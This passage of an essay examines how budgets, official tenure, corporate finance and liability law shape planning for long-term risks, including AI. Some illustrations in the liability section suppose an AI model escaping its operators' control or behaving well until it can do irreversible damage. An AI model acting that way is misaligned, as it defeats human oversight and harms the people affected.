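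The budget holder keeps some money back in case α₂, which scales the value of later spending, turns out to be high, perhaps because of a flu outbreak. If no such need arises, it spends the reserve anyway, since it gains nothing by returning the money. The last purchases are wasteful when the value of one more dollar, α₂v′(x₂), is below the social cost of raising that dollar.

A government should want an agency that faces a danger with no known date to keep money in reserve. But because its funding expires at the end of the fiscal year, the agency has to empty that reserve every September and start again in October.

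The Justice Department is an exception, because it has been able to carry unused IT money into later years since 1992 (Chicago Booth Review, 2013). The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* reports that the department did 3.4% of its annual IT spending in the last week of the year. The figure for IT across the government was 12.3%. The quality of the department's projects also did not drop at the end of the year, but that finding rests on 15 projects, only one of which dated from the last week. The evidence on quality is therefore very weak, though the evidence on timing is fairly good.

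In an earlier version of the study, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) estimated that an agency allowed to carry over all its unspent funds could get the same value from 87 cents as it now gets from a dollar. A three-month grace period would achieve almost three-quarters of that gain. Both estimates assume that Congress doesn't respond by cutting the next budget. If it deducted every dollar saved, no agency would bother to save. The study covers procurement in general, so it doesn't show that officials allowed to keep a reserve would spend it on long-term risks.

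### Reform and the case for annual control

The commission made 28 recommendations in March 2024. It wanted to replace PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System that merges programming and budgeting, and to arrange the budget by military capability. Its changes would let the department carry 5% of its operating money into a second year and reprogram larger sums without prior approval. The department could also start some new programs under stopgap funding, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* (2024), only those that the president had requested and that both chambers, or their spending committees, had approved.

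Most of these changes would make the process faster or more flexible but do little to make anyone look beyond five years. The commission did, however, want strategic analysis to continue year-round and inform decisions earlier.

Progress has been partial. In the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, Congress gave the Department of Defense 60 days to set up a team to oversee the changes. In January 2025 the department described 26 initiatives it aimed to complete by 2028, several of which depended on Congress. By then, lawmakers had raised the limit on small transfers, which stood at $15 million. In July 2025 the department used *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) to request the 5% carry-over and limits of $25 million to $40 million on small transfers in the main accounts.

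In 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, still described its budgeting as the old four-phase process. Its *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page says that it looks forward to working with Congress on reforms. McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* (August 2026) reports that lawmakers supported some of the administration's spending ambitions but resisted the way the Pentagon wanted to spend the money. The American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (October 2026) puts more of the blame on the Pentagon, whose incentives it describes as favouring continuity over experiment.

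Legislatures have good reasons to keep annual control. A government that must ask for money every year has to explain how it spent the last round, and elected members can stop what they dislike. The framers of the US constitution thought this so important for the military that they barred Congress from funding armies for more than two years at a time. They feared a standing army that no longer needed anyone's consent. Today's appropriators worry that the Defense Department still can't pass a financial audit. In 2024 they wrote that "caution is paramount when considering the relaxation of financial controls".

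Annual votes also let a legislature revise a plan when the forecast behind it changes, as AI forecasts have.

These arguments are stronger against the commission's proposal for larger transfers without prior approval, which would take decisions away from Congress, than against its proposal for a 5% carry-over. The carry-over would leave 95% of operating money on the annual cycle, and Congress would already have approved the other 5% for the same broad purpose. If Liebman and Mahoney's estimates are even roughly right, refusing the carry-over costs more than the control is worth.

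### Early preparation: the post-quantum switch

The US government has nevertheless prepared early for at least one harm with no known date. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic. Nobody was close to building one in 2016, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements. After years of public attempts to break the candidates, NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

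The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for when to start replacing encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch systems, and z the years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect everything. For example, if medical records must stay private for ten years and their system takes eight years to convert, work needs to start 18 years before the encryption can be broken. The usual comparison is between lead time (y) and the time left (z). Mosca's rule adds x because a spy can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later. This made the danger partly a present one, an advantage that people seeking money to address other long-term risks often lack.

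The switch to quantum-resistant encryption also had deadlines and people responsible for it. A 2022 national security memorandum set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. Later that year, the White House budget office told each agency to name someone to lead the work, list its vulnerable systems annually and estimate the cost of replacing them. In July 2024, the Office of the National Cyber Director estimated the total cost at about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year, excluding national security systems. NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 would discourage widely used older algorithms after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Agencies still have to secure the money each year, but they now have a cost estimate to support their requests and a list of systems to replace.

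On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

There was some luck in this, since the models might have found a flaw in the new standards instead. But if NIST had waited for a firm date before starting, and the work had taken as long as it did, the replacements would still be years away. The government still has to install them, and funding for that follows the ordinary budget calendar. A defence official who decided this week to finish well before 2035 would find the fiscal 2028 request almost complete, and would have to push through a late change, move money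 from something else, or wait for October 2028.

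## Tours of duty and long weapons programmes

By October 2028, the official who asked for the money may well have changed jobs. Researchers have documented this problem well in US weapons programmes, measuring both how long the programmes take and how long their managers stay.

### Four managers or eight

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the most expensive weapons programmes every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of them and reports that the average time to deliver a major new weapon is over 12 years, up from the year before. GAO expects the average to keep rising because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates.

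Estimates of how long managers stay differ by nearly a factor of two. GAO found an average of 17.2 months in 2007. *Management Perspectives Pertaining to Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches, Volume 4*, a 2013 study by Arena, Blickstein and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found 33 months. A 12-year programme would go through 8.4 managers at the GAO figure and 4.4 at the RAND figure.

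The smaller number of managers is easier to believe. Arena and colleagues averaged only tenures that had ended, while the GAO figure may include managers who were partway through theirs. Both numbers can come from the same set of people, as Snider (2011) found in *An Analysis of the Relationship Between the Professionalism of Defense Acquisition Program Managers ...* In his data, completed tenures averaged 32.4 months, but managers had served an average of only 17.3 months when their programmes filed a report. If tenures have mean μ and standard deviation σ, someone who visits at a random moment will find that the current manager has served, on average,

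(μ² + σ²) / 2μ

With a mean of 32.4 months and a standard deviation of 14.2, that comes to about 19 months, close to what Snider found.

The managers' superiors may leave even sooner. Michael Sullivan of GAO told Congress that the under secretaries in charge of weapons buying had averaged 20 months in office since 1987, according to Nextgov's *Official*.

### Who meets the cost of an optimistic estimate

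A new programme competes for money on its estimated cost and delivery date. Suppose its first manager promises delivery in eight years, and in year seven it becomes clear that the work will take twelve. If each manager stays for 33 months, the third is now in charge. The first may have been promoted for getting the programme approved, and the second for meeting the early milestones. The third has to explain the delay to Congress and can truthfully say that somebody else made the estimate.

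A more candid first manager might have lost the money to a programme with a more optimistic forecast. Any credit for accuracy would also have come years after the manager left, and under the weighting model described earlier, a manager on a 33-month tour has little reason to care about credit that comes so late.

Colleen Preston, a former lawyer for the House Armed Services Committee, told Snider that managers who testified about their programmes often said, "It didn't happen on my watch." She and Jon Etherton, who had worked for the equivalent Senate committee, said this was why Congress cared about tenure. Lawmakers wanted both continuity and somebody to hold responsible.

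Some of GAO's recent findings fit this account. GAO found programmes keeping their delivery dates while earlier steps slipped, which is convenient for a manager who will leave before delivery. It also found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025 joined with technology that wasn't ready, although the scheme was meant to finish programmes within five years. But GAO does not attribute either problem to rotation, and optimism also helps the contractor win the contract and the armed service secure its share of the budget. A manager who expected to stay for twelve years would face the same pressure to promise too much, but would have a better reason to resist it.

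### Snider's test of the link

Reformers had argued for decades that better-qualified managers who stayed longer would produce better results. Snider, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School and a former army officer, could not find a study testing this, so he carried one out.

He used about 1,250 of the defence department's reports to Congress on major programmes, covering 1997 to 2010. They included 190 programmes, from warships to radios, and 399 completed tenures. His main measure of results was the percentage by which a programme's estimated cost per unit differed from its approved baseline. He recorded this for every report and at the end of each manager's tenure, and also tried a version that only classed each change as favourable or unfavourable. He separately recorded whether the programme had reported a breach, meaning that it expected to miss an approved limit on cost, schedule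 or performance.

He then ran regressions, which estimate how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. In simplified form, the cost model was

Vₜ = a + b × tenure + c × Vₜ₋₁ + other factors + error

Here Vₜ is the cost variance in the current period and Vₜ₋₁ the variance in the previous one. The coefficient b is the change, in percentage points, associated with one more month in post. The other factors were whether the manager was military or civilian, the armed service, the type of weapon, whether it was in development or production, and its unit cost, as a rough measure of complexity.

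| Model | Change in unit cost variance per extra month in post (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Every report, tenure only | −0.085 | 0.036 |
| Every report, all factors | −0.044 | 0.033 |
| End of tenure, tenure only | −0.067 | 0.051 |
| End of tenure, all factors | −0.009 | 0.040 |

Negative numbers mean longer tenure went with lower costs. Only the first number is statistically significant, and in that model tenure explained half of one per cent of the variation. Once Snider included all the factors, the link was no longer significant. Tenure also had almost no relationship with breaches.

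Snider's other results were slightly less clear-cut than the summary of the study suggests. Programmes with civilian managers did better on several measures, including breaches, but civilians also tended to run simpler programmes. The difference in cost variance was not significant in the full models. Snider had expected the Air Force to do best because it had the most developed career path for managers. The Army did better on cost, though its programmes tended to be less complex.

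In the last model, extending a tenure from 33 months to 48 would lower unit cost by about 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% range from a saving of 1.3 points to an increase of 1.0. If the model omits the previous manager's result and the controls for complexity and type of weapon, the range extends to a saving of about 2.7 points. Even that is small compared with the standard deviation of the cost variance at the end of a tenure, which was 14 points. This is reasonable evidence that an extra year or so in post has little effect on costs, at least as the department reports them.

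The study is much weaker evidence about optimistic estimates, because it links each result to whoever was in post at the time. In the example above, the first manager would look good and the third would look bad. Snider acknowledged that a manager's influence can appear after they leave, and that he had to simplify to deal with this. A better test would compare whole programmes that had few managers with those that had many, or follow each manager's promises through to delivery.

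The data have other limits. Most tenures lasted between about eighteen months and four years, so they are weak evidence of what a ten-year manager would do. Programme offices supplied the figures, and nobody audited them. Snider dropped any programme report showing a cost rise or fall of more than 100%, which removed some of the worst overruns along with the statistical anomalies. The median cost variance was zero, which is surprising given American weapons buying's reputation for overruns and may mean that some programmes had reset their baselines after earlier increases. Results also affect tenure, since superiors may remove failing managers early or promote successful ones early. These departures would bias the estimate in opposite directions.

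Snider concluded that managers' qualifications and tenure either don't matter or have an effect his analysis failed to detect. He leaned towards thinking that other factors usually matter more than the manager. Preston gave him the example of the MX nuclear missile, which she thought succeeded because it had political support, steady funding and technology that arrived in time. He therefore recommended that officials stop emphasising tenure and that everyone involved in a programme share ownership of it. That may be fairer to managers, but it brings back Thompson's problem of many hands.

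Two years later, Arena and colleagues asked only whether tenures had lengthened since the department issued new guidance in 2005 and 2007. They could not tell, because too many managers were still in their jobs. The claim that rotation encourages optimistic promises therefore still depends mostly on reasoning about incentives and on testimony like Preston's.

### Tenure rules that did not work

Since the 1950s, officials have tried to keep programme managers in post for longer. Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* lists many of the attempts, including a committee's 1956 call for five-year tenures and a 1965 directive that set a three-year minimum. In 1984 Congress required managers to stay for four years or until their programme completed a major milestone. By 1990 only six of 94 managers had done so, according to a House committee report that Snider describes.

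Average tenure was 32 months in that report and 32.4 months in Snider's data for 1997 to 2010. Tenure had risen in the Army and the Air Force but fallen in the Navy, so the overall average barely changed despite a major 1990 law on the training and careers of weapons buyers.

The rules failed largely because officers' careers depended on breaking them. Ellen Lord, a former head of weapons buying, told a Senate hearing that military managers often left early because they had become generals or admirals, or because they needed other experience to compete for promotion. An officer who stayed for the full four years could miss a staff job or a place at a war college. But some officers would retire if they were forced to stay, as Acquisition Talk points out.

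### The reform of November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, announced another attempt. His memo replaces the officials who oversaw groups of programmes with "portfolio acquisition executives", who have wider powers. *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform* (Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the executives and programme managers will serve at least four years. Their pay will depend partly on delivery times, competition and mission outcomes, and they can lose their posts for poor performance or chronic delays. A draft of the memo, described in Breaking Defense's *Draft memo reveals potentially sweeping Pentagon acquisition reforms* (2025), also allowed two-year extensions for the executives.

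According to the directive quoted by DefenseScoop, each executive will be "the single accountable official" for the results of a portfolio. Executives will be able to move money between programmes, though Congress must approve some of the budget changes this requires. They can also waive technical standards that are not required by law or for safety. According to Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025), the services have two years to transfer all major programmes to the new system.

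The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, released with the memo, admits that the department has often broken its own rules on how long managers should stay in their posts. Its new commitment is to assess how tenure affects careers and to adjust how the services assign people, which is weaker than the memo's four-year minimum.

If the four-year minimum holds and managers leave as soon as it ends, a 12-year programme will have three managers instead of four or five. With six-year terms it would have two. The reform depends more on making programmes faster, which is sound in principle because a manager with a six-year term could stay for the whole of a five-year programme. But the existing fast-track scheme is a discouraging precedent, as GAO found that some of the scheme's programmes were ending without producing anything troops could use.

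The new incentives also focus on speed. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, told Breaking Defense that putting speed first means accepting higher costs, lower performance or both, which the memo did not acknowledge. An executive who adds six months of testing will see the delay on a public scorecard and perhaps in their pay. If skipping the tests causes a failure fifteen years later, they will probably have left. For long-term risks, making a single official accountable is an improvement only if some of the consequences that official faces depend on what happens later.

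Early practice has been mixed. In July 2026, Collins (2026) reported in *Space Force Establishes 9 PAEs* that only four of the Space Force's nine portfolio posts had permanent appointees. The same month, the Air Force moved Brigadier General Joshua Williams from one portfolio to another (Bennet, 2026, *USAF Names Brig. Gen. Joshua Williams to Lead C3BM Acquisition Portfolio*). The title of portfolio acquisition executive was then about eight months old, though he may have done the earlier job for longer under its previous name. In August, Edwards (2026) reported in *Lt. Gen. Francisco Lozano Nominated for Dual Acquisition Leadership Role* that the president had nominated one general to run the Army's missile and artillery portfolio as well as the technology office he already led. These are only three cases, and the first four-year terms under the reform cannot end before late 2029.

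### Naval Reactors

The 1984 act that set the four-year rule for programme managers also preserved in law a 1982 executive order that gives the director of Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, an eight-year term. Most directors have kept to it. Of the six who have completed their service since the order, four stayed for about eight years, one stayed for more than six, and John Richardson left after less than three to become the Navy's most senior officer.

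Promotion probably explains much of the difference. A programme manager is typically a colonel or a navy captain who has to move to be promoted, but the director is already a four-star admiral and has almost no higher post to move to. Richardson took one of the few posts that would count as a step up. Ending a director's term early is also difficult, because the secretaries of energy and the navy must agree and the president must approve.

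The director has broad authority as well as a long term in office. Naval Reactors controls the design, building, operation and disposal of the Navy's reactors, and the director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, with a budget in each. The office also sets training standards for the people who run the reactors, and the director personally interviews officers who want to join. The executive order requires the director to have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, so each new director already knows the work. Of all the posts in the defence department, this one comes closest to passing all six tests of ownership.

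The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents during the Cold War. Two American nuclear submarines sank, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, although a reactor shutdown may have kept the *Thresher* from resurfacing. The programme itself reported much of this safety record, but GAO auditors who examined its facilities on land in 1991 judged their safety practices adequate.

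One success is not enough to separate the effect of long tenure from the effects of strict training, generous funding and technical authority. Reactor safety is also easier to manage than many long-term risks because a crew living beside the reactor can notice mistakes at once. Disposal is a better comparison for those risks. The reactor core in a modern attack submarine should last for the ship's whole life of about 33 years, so at least four directors will be responsible for it before anyone has to dismantle it. Even with eight-year terms, disposal therefore depends on handover between directors.

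Very long tenure had drawbacks here too. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded the programme, ran it for more than thirty years, until 1982. The Navy later censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built its submarines. His successors serve eight-year terms, which give them time to see projects through without letting one person stay for decades.

### The Office of Net Assessment

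Andrew Marshall held his post even longer, but with far less power. He became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973 and stayed until 2015, when he was 93. The office compared the military strengths and weaknesses of the United States and its rivals, often looking decades ahead. In the early 1990s, it studied how precision weapons and computer networks would change warfare. It was also early to treat China as a long-term competitor.

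Marshall held his post long enough to take responsibility for long-term risks, but he could not order a weapon, cancel one or move money between programmes. His office had a small research budget and access to the secretary of defence, but it could extend other people's planning horizons only if they chose to take its advice. Most of its main assessments were secret, so outsiders cannot properly check how often they were right. Senator Charles Grassley complained for years that the office spent money on contractors' papers instead of producing the assessments it existed to write.

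The office depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the department. The Pentagon considered closing it in 2013, and supporters, including some in Congress, helped save it. In March 2025 Hegseth ordered its closure in a memo that reassigned the staff and asked for a plan to rebuild the office around his own priorities. A later secretary could close a new office of the same name just as quickly unless Congress gives it firmer protection. Congress has meanwhile told the department to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI, a subject that would once have suited Marshall's office well.

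## What sets an AI company's planning horizon

The companies that build advanced AI can pay for their own long-term plans, whereas Congress may abolish or refuse to fund a government office that looks decades ahead. The companies can also act much faster than the Pentagon. They follow several schedules at once, from a few weeks to about two decades, and the longest mostly concern computing power.

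### Releases, contracts and funding rounds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and had followed it with Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 by late October 2026. A nine-month safety study would span several such releases. Customers can change suppliers between releases, so a disappointing model soon affects sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links a weak third quarter partly to people's dislike of the three newer models.

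In that weak quarter, revenue rose by 47%, from $11.6 billion the quarter before to $17.0 billion. A year earlier, it was $1.4 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from an amended version of the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. When investors expect growth like this, a one-quarter delay is expensive.

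Computing contracts run much longer. By the time of that filing, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and more than 160 years at the rate of a year earlier. Data centres need land, chips and electricity that suppliers can't provide at short notice, and companies that order late pay more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It named this spending and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching programme as main reasons for its $567 million operating loss.

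Fundraising connects the two schedules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026) describes a private round that raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz estimated that the company had $131 billion before the sale. Even if it had received all the proceeds, it would have had less than a quarter of what it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

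These contracts commit the company to growth. If Anthropic held back a model for a year on safety grounds, it would still owe money for the computers but wouldn't have the new model's revenue. How much this would hurt depends on whether it could postpone deliveries or rent out the spare capacity. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down alone.

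Anthropic's planning horizon is long for computing capacity but may be much shorter for harm to other people. The company itself bears the consequences if it orders too few computers, as it did in the third quarter, but if a model causes damage in 2036, others may bear most of it.

### Do stock markets make companies short-sighted?

The best-known evidence that companies sacrifice long-term value for short-term earnings comes from a survey of 401 financial executives. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked how much value the executives would sacrifice to keep earnings smooth. About 78% would sacrifice some, with 52% accepting a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would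 delay a new project even if it meant a small loss of value. Safety testing that no law requires is also discretionary. But most of the executives willing to sacrifice value would give up only a little, and the survey measured what they said they would do, not what they did.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing: A Puzzle?* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared public American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The public companies invested substantially less and increased investment less when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, which is consistent with managers protecting the share price. But the data did not separate research spending from other investment, and matching on size meant that the public companies were small. *Investment Differences between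 Public and Private Firms* (Feldman et al., 2021) used corporate tax returns and found that public companies invested more than private ones, particularly in research and development. Frontier developers are very large and spend heavily on research, so the second study probably describes them better.

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that corporate short-termism is a serious problem. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he pointed out that critics had been complaining about it since around 1980. If they had been right, American companies should have been in trouble decades later, yet their profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Investors had also long funded start-ups that were years from making money. Mark Roe of Harvard Law School made a similar argument in *Missing the Target* (2022), noting that corporate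 research spending had grown and that markets put high values on technology companies whose profits lay far in the future.

Anthropic's valuation supports Kaplan and Roe's view that investors can be patient. The company was worth at least $1.7 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, about 25 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors would not pay that much for next year's profits alone. But the valuation is weaker evidence of patience than it looks, because some buyers may expect the profits that would justify it to arrive soon.

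Roe's other argument, which matters more for AI risk, is that people confuse short-termism with selfishness. A company may pollute a river because its managers think only about this quarter, but it may also pollute because the harm falls on people downstream, and then a company with a fifty-year plan would do the same. On this view, a patient AI company could still neglect a harm in 2036 if it would fall on others. The evidence on frontier developers fits Roe's account better than an explanation based on quarterly earnings, since these companies can plan twenty years ahead when their own money is at stake.

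### What going public changes

A listed company has a public share price, and its employees can sell their shares. Anthropic offered its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so anyone who bought at the opening price was down about 13% by the end of the day. One analyst had already set a target of $150, and employees could sell a tenth of their shares immediately (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Employees who sell have less to lose from what happens later, much like an official who has left the post.

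Disappointed shareholders can't easily replace Anthropic's management. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a company set up by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust chooses a majority of the board. The founders can therefore ignore a bad quarter more safely than most chief executives can, and they may stay long enough to see the results of their decisions. But the share price still affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise money and how well it can pay staff in shares.

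Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less for this reason. The first day's trading showed little sign of that. Listing makes the duty slightly easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private company need 2% of its shares to sue over the balance, while those of a listed company need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But courts give directors wide discretion, and a non-shareholder harmed by a model can't sue on this ground.

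A company that goes public must also disclose its risks to investors. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A week after the first filing, Anthropic added that it might soon meet the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety framework. Had the company stayed private, its investors might have learned this, but the public would have had no right to. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers investors' losses at length but has little about everyone else's, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Disclosure to investors mainly protects a company against lawsuits from its shareholders and doesn't oblige it to reduce the risks.

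OpenAI remains private. In *AI*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed draft papers by June but was now expected to list in 2027. Until it lists, private contracts set most of its obligations to outside investors.

Quarterly reporting may become optional in the United States. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, argued that rigid rules had kept companies and investors from choosing the frequency that suits them. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), four professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.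 The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) page still listed the change as a proposed rule at the end of July, and the Wharton article still described it as one on 24 November.

Many investors dislike the idea of less frequent earnings reports. Professional bodies have warned that it would widen information gaps and raise costs (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). According to Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, no federal rule proposal has ever drawn so much opposition.

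The change would probably do little for long-term risk either way. Companies could still publish quarterly earnings and hold quarterly calls with investors, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out, and competitors that kept doing so would put pressure on the rest. Britain dropped its requirement in 2014, a precedent Atkins cited in remarks to Thomson Reuters. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal (2017) found that fewer than 10% of British companies had stopped quarterly reports by the end of 2015. They found no significant effect on investment from either introducing or dropping the requirement. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018), however, found that American companies between 1950 and 1970 invested less after they had to report more often. But even that result concerns investment in factories and equipment, which would benefit the company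 itself.

### Making later harm the company's own cost

Liability is a more direct answer to Roe's objection. Even a selfish company has a reason to prevent its products from doing damage if it expects to pay for that damage.

A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year gives a payment due in ten years 39% of full weight, and one due in twenty years 15%. The official on a 33-month tour in the earlier weighting model gave a ten-year harm about 2% of full weight. Executives leave their jobs too, but those who own shares can lose money long before a payment is due. If investors expect a large claim in 2036, they pay less for the shares now. The price falls for this reason only if investors know about the danger and believe that a court will make the company pay.

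Courts sometimes make AI companies pay for harm years after it began. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over books it had started downloading from pirate libraries about four years earlier, in 2021. This was easier to prove than most AI harms, because the company had copies of the books and the law specifies damages for each infringement.

A harm from a more capable system could be much harder to trace. Suppose a model helps someone attack a power grid in 2034. The victims would have to show which model the attacker used, that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that the attack would not have happened otherwise. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, would remove only the need to prove a lack of care. The deadline for suing may also pass before anyone discovers what happened, and the company may no longer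 exist.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell showed that people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, take part in too many risky activities, and buy too little liability insurance.

Suppose a company worth A risks causing harm H, and a safeguard reduces the chance of that harm by Δp. Society gains Δp × H from the safeguard, but if H is larger than A, the company gains at most Δp × A. The next table assumes that the company is worth $100 billion, that it would always have to pay for the harm, up to its full worth, and that the safeguard reduces the chance of harm by one percentage point.

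| Size of harm | Value of safeguard to society | Value of safeguard to company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The company would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion harm, because it can't lose more than it is worth. It would reject a $3 billion safeguard, although society would gain $10 billion from it. Making the harm ten times worse wouldn't change the company's decision, because its maximum loss would stay the same.

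Anthropic's market value is well above $1 trillion, so on paper it could pay for the harm in the third row. But most of that value comes from expected future profits, and a company whose model had done $1 trillion of damage might earn little. Suppliers with long computing contracts could also have claims on its assets. A smaller developer would have less to lose, and a large one could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money, since parent companies aren't normally liable for their subsidiaries' debts.

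In the worst cases, there may be no court left to award damages and nobody to collect them. The prospect of paying damages therefore can't deter a company from causing human extinction, though its managers have other reasons to avoid it.

### Punitive damages for warning accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took, meaning the risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to cover.

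Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a lesser accident of a related kind, perhaps by escaping its operators' control and doing $100 million of damage before they stop it. To make the developer's expected payment equal the expected catastrophic harm, the court needs to set the punitive award at

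$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

A company worth $100 billion can pay this award and knows it might have to. The safeguard the company rejected under ordinary liability now looks more attractive if it also reduces the risk of the catastrophe, because a lower risk means a smaller award.

American law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil wants them to apply even without such conduct. The award in the example is also 100 times the compensation for the accident, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution. Legislatures could change the rule on conduct, but they would find the constitutional limit much harder to avoid.

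A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Experts disagree about AI risk by several orders of magnitude, so the award would vary just as widely. The method also depends on a smaller accident happening first, as a warning. If the chance of such an accident fell from 10% to 0.5% while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same, the award would have to rise to $200 billion, which the company couldn't pay. Weil's proposal therefore works best for dangers that tend to cause smaller accidents first. It would do little about a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible damage.

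### Insurance and the nuclear pool

Compulsory insurance could make more money available for victims and give insurers a reason to check a developer's precautions. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends it for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms and wider punitive damages for uninsurable ones. According to Shavell's later work on compulsory insurance, it improves a company's behaviour if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, the company pays the same premium whatever it does and may take less care.

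Some insurers, however, have moved to limit their coverage of AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by many American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurers worry less about one large claim than about a single faulty model causing thousands of claims on the same day.

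These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. They may also increase pressure on developers, because an uninsured customer has more reason to sue the supplier or demand a safer product. Developers have little insurance of their own. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, which is 0.03% of $1 trillion. Another person familiar with the policy thought the $300 million figure was far too high.

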